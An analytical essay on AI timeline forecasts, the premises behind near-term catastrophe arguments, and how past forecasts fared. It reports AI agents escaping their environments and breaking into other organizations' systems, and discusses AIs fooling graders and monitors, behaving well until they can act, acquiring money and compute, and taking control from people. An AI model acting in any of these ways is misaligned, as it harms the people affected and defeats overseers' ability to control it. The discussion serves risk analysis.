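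Many people who expect early dates reply that superhuman AIs would invent ways around the bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) starts from Cotra's prediction that, a year or two after such AIs begin inventing their own successors, they would probably have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Speed of thought is a serious reason to expect something in this direction, because technology would surely advance much more slowly if everyone's brain ran 50 times slower, so AIs that ran 50 times faster than people ought to speed it up. Erdil assumed that the first AI workers wouldn't be much faster than people at most jobs, and his estimates gave little weight to later ones that might be. But faster thinking doesn't shorten physical processes such as concrete setting, and nobody knows how much of the work consists of waiting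 for them.

Forecasters won't be able to settle the argument quickly with growth statistics. Epoch estimates that official figures have understated recent American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, and that the gap could reach two points by 2028. But this income comes from selling chips, so it doesn't show that Nvidia's customers have become more productive.

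### Institutions as the limit

A forecaster could accept that AI will gain all the abilities it now lacks and still expect the world to change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people will adopt and control much as they did earlier ones, and they object to treating it as a separate species. Normal technologies can still be important, as their examples of electricity and the internet show. They distinguish advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products, and they argue that adoption will take decades.

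Their best evidence comes from decisions that can badly hurt people, such as those in medicine. Organizations in these fields mostly still use simple statistical formulas that are decades old, because nobody can foresee how a more complex system will behave in use. The software company Epic sold a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, quotes this passage in its rebuttal, *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*.

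The way hospitals adopt AI may not predict how offices will. In a survey of 1,106 American workers, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that 20% had handed AI at least one task that a coworker or contractor used to do. Factories took much longer to benefit from electricity, but the survey counted anyone who had handed over a single task. A company can let its staff do that without reorganizing, the step that took factories so long.

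The two men updated their view in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace more than capability will. They criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and point out that some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same. They are equally critical of people who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

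In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and skeptics answer that new drugs will still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but think the skeptics should also consider that regulators could change how trials work, for instance by accepting more testing on computers. On this view, the length of the delay is partly a political choice, so forecasters can't predict it from the history of electricity.

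They also doubt that AI is as close to automating research as its scores suggest. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. In Epoch's test, models also did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment.

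Kapoor and colleagues give no date. Their argument gives strong reason to expect a long wait between AGI and a transformed economy, but only weak reason to expect AGI itself to come late. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to let AI do its own research, and its staff are unusually willing to use AI. Kokotajlo's milestones don't depend on adoption, so he could accept nearly everything the essay says about hospitals, courts and schools and hardly change his median. He would have reason to change his mind only if the gap between checkable and open-ended work persisted inside AI companies too.

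### The outside view

Some of the most distant dates come from people who deliberately ignore what AI can do. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely someone should think AGI is if they knew only when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet succeeded. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. His answer was an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. He called this a semi-informative prior, a starting point that forecasters then adjust using whatever else they know.

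The method treats each year of research as an attempt with an unknown but constant chance of success, and every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Counting 64 failures from 1956, when the field got its name, to 2020, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But it would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which is absurd.

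Davidson therefore chose a more sensible chance for the first year, f, by looking at how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded. The rule becomes

chance of success next year = 1 / (1/f + n)

His central value for f was about 1 in 300. After 64 failures, that gives a 1 in 364 chance of success in the next year and about a 4% chance by 2036. Setting f to 1 in 100 raises the chance by 2036 to 9%, and setting it to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to 1.5%. With so few failures, the result depends mostly on f, which is a judgment about which past projects resemble AI.

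Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort, because AI research uses far more people and chips now than it did in 1956. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose to about 8% when he counted attempts by the growth in research effort, and to about 15% when he used the growth in computation. The headline numbers are a weighted average of many such versions.

A forecaster who relied only on this prior would ignore nearly everything people have learned about AI. The prior gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century, while the median member of the 2026 expert panel gave a demanding version of AGI an 80% chance. Most of that difference must come from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out.

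Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be to make AGI by 2036 likely. If the 8% is spread evenly over the years from 2020 to 2036, about 5% remains for the final ten, which is odds of 1 to 19 in favor. The forecaster multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the events since 2020 are if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
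|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 50 | 72% |

A ratio of 19 doesn't seem too high for a period in which AI went from writing shaky paragraphs to finishing a week's worth of programming. But someone who thinks AI was always going to master checkable tasks first, whether AGI was 10 years away or 50, will choose a much lower ratio. Erdil reasoned this way about mathematics in 2025, though he would have chosen a much higher ratio for progress in agency.

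Erdil's own forecasts have become much shorter over time. Before he knew much about AI, he would have said 200 years until the economy grew by 30% a year. His median for the automation of remote work was 40 years in November 2023, 30 in March 2025 and 20 a month later, and his median for full automation is now 14. The milestones aren't quite identical, and nothing that happened in AI between that March and April justified a ten-year change, so each of these numbers is probably uncertain by at least a decade. In the debate, Barnett asked him why he didn't "update all the way" now if every revision makes the wait shorter. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias. That was a fair answer in March 2025, but it is weaker now that he has made two more revisions in the same direction.

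## Why do some researchers expect catastrophe within years?

An early date for superintelligence becomes a forecast of catastrophe only when somebody adds three more claims. People who expect disaster within years word the argument differently, but most of them rely on four premises:

1. Superintelligence will arrive within a few years.
2. By then, developers won't have a reliable way to give it the goals they intend.
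3. Competition will keep them from waiting until they have one.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control from people and keep it.

The first premise is a short timeline. The second and third depend partly on the date, because researchers and diplomats can do more in 25 years than in three. The fourth hardly depends on the date, since it concerns what a superintelligence could do whenever somebody builds one.

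Each premise has to be likely given the ones before it, and the four probabilities multiply. The table shows the result for a forecaster who gives all four the same probability.

| Probability of each premise | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 56% | 10% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 84% | 50% |
| 95% | 81% |

Someone who thinks this kind of catastrophe is more likely than not must be fairly sure of every premise. But someone who finds each premise only slightly more likely than not still arrives at a 10% chance of catastrophe, which many people in the field find alarming. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out in *How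 worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

Some critics reject only the first premise. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues that AI systems have improved parts of themselves but have never kept the whole process going without people. He compares this with seventy years of attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals, in which reactions that work separately can fail when chemists combine them. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring a self-sustaining loop from a list of working parts. But AI research, unlike a cell, doesn't have to be self-sustaining to be useful, because a company can automate most of it, let people fill the gaps, and still go much faster. Klainerman doesn't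 argue that a superintelligence would be safe, so his essay gives little reassurance to readers who expect one.

### Who expects it, and on what conditions

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to self-improving superintelligence. Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views within days and that researchers at Anthropic backed the warning. Two days later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

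| Person | Estimate | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | One in three for superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One year | No slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | Nearer 10% than 1% for an AI takeover | One year | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% that AI kills everyone | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% that everyone dies | None | None stated |
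| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Extinction is the expected outcome | None | Somebody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods |

Christiano's one in three is about when a capability will arrive. He told Patel that the risk of takeover over the same year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which could mean 6% almost as easily as 10%. He thinks the risk is significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without serious precautions. His alarm comes mostly from the first premise. In 2023 he gave only a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030, so his dates have moved a long way, but Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano now describes almost the same world he might have described in 2016.

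Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and is now at the nonprofit Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than people, though he doesn't claim precision. He chose 50% to convey that the most basic disagreements about AI safety remain open. He also thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but he doesn't predict that everyone will be dead by 2036. In a June interview with Tom Reed (2026), he said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years but that it might take 10 to 20. His 50% includes those slower cases, so his probability of catastrophe within a decade is probably lower.

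Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a year. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast, and they treat the outcome as much easier to predict than the date. They came closest to a date in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay they wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The group would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. So they are close to certain of the second and fourth premises but much less sure of the first.

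These estimates are rough, and even one person's can vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton calling 10% over 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, and also putting the existential threat above 50% in April 2024. He may have had different conditions in mind, but he didn't state any.

### Larger groups give lower figures

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high answers. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked another random group about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The two medians are inconsistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome. Mentioning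 a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. A third group, asked about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5%, the same as the first group, which had no deadline. None of the three questions was about the next decade.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers the first of these questions. The models' answer was twice the researchers' median. Language models learn from what people write, and people who think the risk is negligible seldom write about it, so the answer probably reflects the training text more than the risk.

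The 2022 tournament on existential risk produced even lower figures. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Dividing these risks by the two groups' chances of transformative AI by 2070 (16% and 3.75%) gives a conditional risk of about 19% for the experts and 10% for the superforecasters. This calculation is very rough, because the deadlines, the events and the exact groups of experts don't match, and AI could kill everyone without first speeding up the economy. Still, it suggests that most of the eightfold gap in extinction estimates came from the superforecasters' greater doubt that the technology would arrive. Superforecasters who have since moved their dates earlier should also have raised their estimates of risk, unless they have found a new reason to think AI is safe.

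Two newer surveys collected opinions instead of probabilities. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports on a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and concludes that existential threats did not dominate the answers. These results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about present harms and may want a slowdown because of either. Neither survey shows that most researchers accept the argument for near-term catastrophe.

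### Can developers choose a superintelligence's goals?

Developers train an AI by rewarding behavior they like. They can't set its goals directly, and they can't yet tell with much confidence what those goals are. Stuart Russell wrote in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that researchers were only beginning to understand what even the simplest decision-making systems are really pursuing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) doubts that researchers have made much progress since.

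A system that can carry out a difficult plan in a changing world must keep steering towards some result, and the argument for catastrophe requires no other kind of wanting. A chess program, for example, defends its king without having feelings about winning. The AI doesn't need to hate people either. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Many people first object that an AI has no wants. Gowers raised this objection with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never released. He now counts it among the objections that make specialists roll their eyes because they answered it long ago.

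Irving says the leading companies all have roughly the same plan. They train a model to have a good character, use models to help supervise the training of stronger models, and monitor the results closely for bad behavior. He thinks this could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and he expects a "phase shift" once models are better than the people supervising them.

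His doubts come partly from experience. Around 2022, DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team then trained it to write poetry too, its factual answers were still fine, but it wrote horrible racist poems. The earlier training hadn't carried over to the new kind of task. Developers can fix a failure like that by changing the data and trying again. But in a 2023 essay in TIME, Yudkowsky argued that the first critical attempt with superintelligence has to succeed, because people who lose control of it can't try again.

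**Current models mostly behave well.** Irving and Dario Amodei argued at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about whether this would last as models grew. Amodei thought it would if a model was trained on plenty of good behavior. The researcher Quintin Pope goes much further, and told the podcast host Liron Shapira that alignment has been "basically solved".

The good behavior of today's models is weak evidence that superintelligence will be safe if they would probably behave well even in futures where it turns out dangerous. A reader might start with a 50% estimate that superintelligence will be safe, and think today's models would mostly behave well in 95% of the safe futures. If she thinks they would also do so in 80% of the dangerous futures, seeing them behave well raises her estimate only to 54%. If she thinks they would do so in 30% of the dangerous futures, her estimate rises to 76%. Irving is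 close to the first case, since he expects the trouble to start above human level. Pope presumably thinks a method that was going to fail would already be failing more visibly.

Events in 2026 gave both of them some evidence. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into other organizations' systems. These break-ins make it hard to describe current practice as "basically solved". But people noticed them, and the companies could still correct the agents involved.

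According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing known faults in training will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion. Combining several approaches could give a good chance of success even if each is unpromising alone. Three independent methods with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one works. The methods probably aren't independent, though, since a model clever enough to fool its graders might also fool its monitors.

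AI would also speed up the work toward superintelligence that makes alignment urgent. Suppose that at today's pace alignment would take 20 more years and superintelligence six. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, superintelligence arrives in about seven months and alignment in two years. For alignment to come first, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as superintelligence research.

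Irving told Reed that theoretical work on alignment may be unusually easy to automate, because AIs can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Theory also needs few chips, while people trying to make AI more capable have to wait for training runs. But a proof about a mathematical model of an AI is useful only if the model resembles the real AI, and a proof checker can't verify that. Somebody has to judge the resemblance, and by then the best judge available may be the kind of AI whose honesty is in question.

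### Would competition really prevent a pause?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already told the World Economic Forum that they favored a slower pace but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The US government has mostly treated slowing down as the greater danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary as saying that a pause is impossible "because the Chinese won't pause".

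This premise depends on what people choose to do, so it is the easiest of the four to make false. Irving thinks fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and political leaders, could substantially slow development if they agreed. If nine people each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all nine would agree only 13% of the time. But their decisions wouldn't be independent, because each has much more reason to slow down once the others have promised to. That is why many of them ask for coordination and few offer to go first. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

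Christiano doesn't think the leading companies' security is good enough to protect a very powerful model. If a company built one and held it back for safety, thieves might well take the model or the methods behind it. The company would then have given up its lead without stopping others from using what it had built.

**Warning signs would bring a response.** In 2026 they did, to a limited extent. After OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. The US government also acted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. In five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving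 too fast or should slow down. President Trump still rejected calls for a slowdown.

Officials showed that they could hold back a model quickly, so people who expected governments to do nothing were wrong. But a few weeks' delay doesn't give alignment researchers much time. Restricting a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally for AI research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. Christiano doubts that current risk assessment methods would even detect problems during one. Warnings also have limits. The agents that caused alarm in 2026 were too clumsy to avoid notice, but a more capable system with something to hide would have every reason to behave well until it no longer had to.

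### Is intelligence enough to take control?

People who accept the fourth premise usually argue that AI could far surpass human ability. Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, where within about a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. They expect the same in science, business and war. Christiano thinks that if AIs were much better than people at almost everything, people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling them.

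Go has fixed rules, though, and a player needs only good moves to win. Taking over a country requires money, equipment and cooperation, and the cleverest people in a society seldom run it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described how AI agents might acquire some of these. According to Axios, he imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Each step looks like ordinary business, and the agents wouldn't need robots because they could hire people for the physical work.

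Irving uses Lyndon Johnson to show how someone can gain power by using an institution's rules better than everyone else. As Senate majority leader, Johnson could decide when to call a vote, so he would sit in the chamber while senators wandered out for a snack and call it once those present favored his side. A superintelligence might find similar openings in every company and government at once. Irving draws a more hopeful lesson. Johnson's tactic worked because he had no equally skilled opponent to expose it, and developers could set equally capable AIs to watch one another. That would help a great deal if the AIs had opposed aims, but AIs from the same company with similar training might share the same flaw or do better by cooperating.

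An AI would find it harder to keep control than to take it, because it depends on chips, power stations and repairs, all of which people still provide. An AI that killed everyone in 2028 would soon stop working. Cotra thinks AI will probably be able to sustain itself without people within ten years, but Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. If Lee is nearer the truth, human extinction within a few years is much less likely than loss of control within a few years, because an AI in control would still need human workers. Even if people survived for this reason, that wouldn't help them regain control.

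People could also lose control without any seizure of power, and this would not require the fourth premise to be true. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (January 2026) suggests that people may be disempowered gradually as well as suddenly, and puts the chance of disempowerment and extinction at possibly more than half. Irving told Reed that even well-aligned machines could leave people economically irrelevant by both producing and consuming everything.

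### Would arrival in 2050 be safer?

The most obvious benefit of a later date is more time for research. If alignment researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a reliable method, they have about a 10% chance of finding one within two years and a 71% chance within 24. With a 0.5% chance each year, which is closer to how Yudkowsky talks, the figures are 1% and 11%. The extra 22 years raise the chance of success by 61 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. People who think alignment is nearly impossible therefore have less to gain from waiting, unless they expect to use the time to stop superintelligence altogether.

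These calculations depend on research making steady progress without a superintelligence to study. If Irving is right that systems behave differently above human level, two more decades of experiments on weaker models might not answer the main question. Theoretical research would be less affected, which is part of his case for investing in it now.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence arrives only around 2040, when the world might be ready for it (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The delay would also give institutions more time. The project's staff don't think anyone can prevent superintelligence for good.

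As computing gets cheaper, a ban on superintelligence becomes harder to enforce. Suppose superintelligence first becomes possible in 2028 with a training run that costs $100 billion, and every country agrees not to build it. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, the same run costs about $220 million by 2050. If better algorithms also halve the computation required every three years, it costs about $1.4 million. The number of organizations able to break the agreement would grow from two or three companies in 2028 to thousands by 2050. Inspectors would have to watch more buildings every year, and missing a single training run could allow someone to build superintelligence.

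That problem arises only if people deliberately delay superintelligence. If it arrives in 2050 because it was hard to invent, almost nobody could have built it in 2049, and the first version may still be too expensive for all but a few companies or governments. Erdil expects the delay to come from this difficulty. In his scenario, developers would have had years to observe nearly human AIs at work, without needing a treaty to last two decades.

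The physical world would probably be more dangerous in 2050 under either kind of delay. By then robots may run many of the mines, factories and power stations, so an AI that took control would no longer need people to keep it running. Better cyber defenses might offset some of that danger. A later arrival therefore weakens the second premise most, could weaken or strengthen the third depending on the reason for the delay, and may well strengthen the fourth.

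## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

The short timeline is the only one of those four premises that people have been able to check against events. Most of the disputed arrival dates are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But many of the same forecasters also predicted what AI would do by 2024, 2025 or 2026, and those predictions show who expected roughly the right pace.

### Tests, revenue and jobs

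In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He had taken part in the forecasting himself. He had argued in a March 2025 essay that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and in August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. He also chose which questions to discuss, so his ranking of the groups deserves more caution than the numbers.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
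|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
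| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. He didn't expect AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. His forecast for the time horizon was better, at six hours by the end of 2026. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, for which his median forecast was $225 billion. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he found none.

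He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. Someone who saw a score rise from 2% to 4%, and expected the same progress to raise a score of 10% to only 12%, would guess eight points too low.

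The time horizon nearly reached the panel's median year-end forecasts before the forecasting round had closed. When the spring 2026 round opened on April 20, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model before the round opened, so panelists were partly forecasting the measurement of an existing model.

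A group that expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner predicted benchmark results more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI scored their forecasts.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
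| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but some of the group had the advantage of answering after OpenAI's o3 model was released. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 scored 24% in December 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before its release. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Even so, the group expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd, who made his forecast later, expected by the end of 2026.

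The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The questionnaire gave them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19 billion. The respondents were some of the most bullish people in the world about AI, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

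The 2022 tournament on existential risk gives a longer test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On three other tests, experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21.4% for mathematics, 25% for general knowledge and 43.5% for reading. Superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

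Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the other group, which favors the experts by 65 to 1. That overstates their advantage, because multiplying treats the four results as independent. They all happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is nearer the 2.5 to 1 between the groups' average probabilities (24.6% and 9.7%).

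Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so their mistakes about AI didn't come from a general tendency to underestimate technological progress. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but neither the median nor individual forecasters beat a simple rule that continued each trend at its existing rate.

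Experts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at researchers' forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an older Metaculus tournament found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores. They had overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, whereas the underestimates of revenue came in later forecasts.

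### The mathematics forecasts

The largest errors concern famous unsolved problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, their median estimate was about 2054. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* puts the previous year's estimate at 27 years, or 2050, so researchers had come to expect a solution slightly later.

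AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 21 months later. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents produced the proof under the direction of the company's mathematicians. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

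The researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think 2026 possible. Someone who thinks an event has the same chance of happening every year, and an even chance of happening within 30 years, gives it about a 4% chance within 21 months. The median researcher probably gave a similar figure, so this is roughly as big a surprise as the olympiad medal was to superforecasters.

Forecasters who gave probabilities did somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, Sarma and colleagues note, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief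 executive, as one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) shows how much a question's wording can delay the forecast date. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, but the question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Journals may take a long time to review the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a University of Waterloo mathematician who ran his own computer checks on the proof, is writing a guide to it for human readers. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by November 22 the guide had 265 pages and still left thirteen steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language.

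The researchers' more important error may be the order in which they expected events to happen. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2050, three years after HLMI, so they apparently thought this was at least as hard as doing every human job. AI has now solved two such problems but still can't do most jobs, which means the researchers badly misjudged the relative difficulty of the two milestones. That is a reason to trust their date for HLMI less, but it doesn't show whether HLMI will come before or after 2047.

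### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it attached numbers to a month-by-month story. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 the group raised this to roughly 70–90%, but it had dropped some expired predictions in between, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

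Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion, and Todd notes that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company at that date. Coding scores were lower than predicted. The scenario had AI solving 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The speedup that AI gives to AI software research as a whole, not just coding, was also well below the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how large it was in early 2025. The time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the group's timeline model or a graph it had published with an error in it.

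The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. If events move at a fraction p of the scenario's pace, AI would reach that point 21/p months after April 2025.

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 60% | March 2028 |

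Kokotajlo used this calculation in August to bring his date for the Automated Coder forward by a month. The calculation assumes that the pace so far will continue. In early 2026 the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved the 65% date from late 2027 to mid-2028. The record so far also does not test the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*, which takes place during 2027. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario describes fast but familiar progress, which somebody extending trends could have predicted without believing in an explosion.

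The scenario was least accurate about how people would react. In its mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a top priority. The AI Futures Project thinks outsiders would probably have heard if that had happened. In the scenario, the leading American company also secures itself against criminal hacking gangs, which the group thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has managed. The scenario was close on the technology itself. It placed Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap is about seven months.

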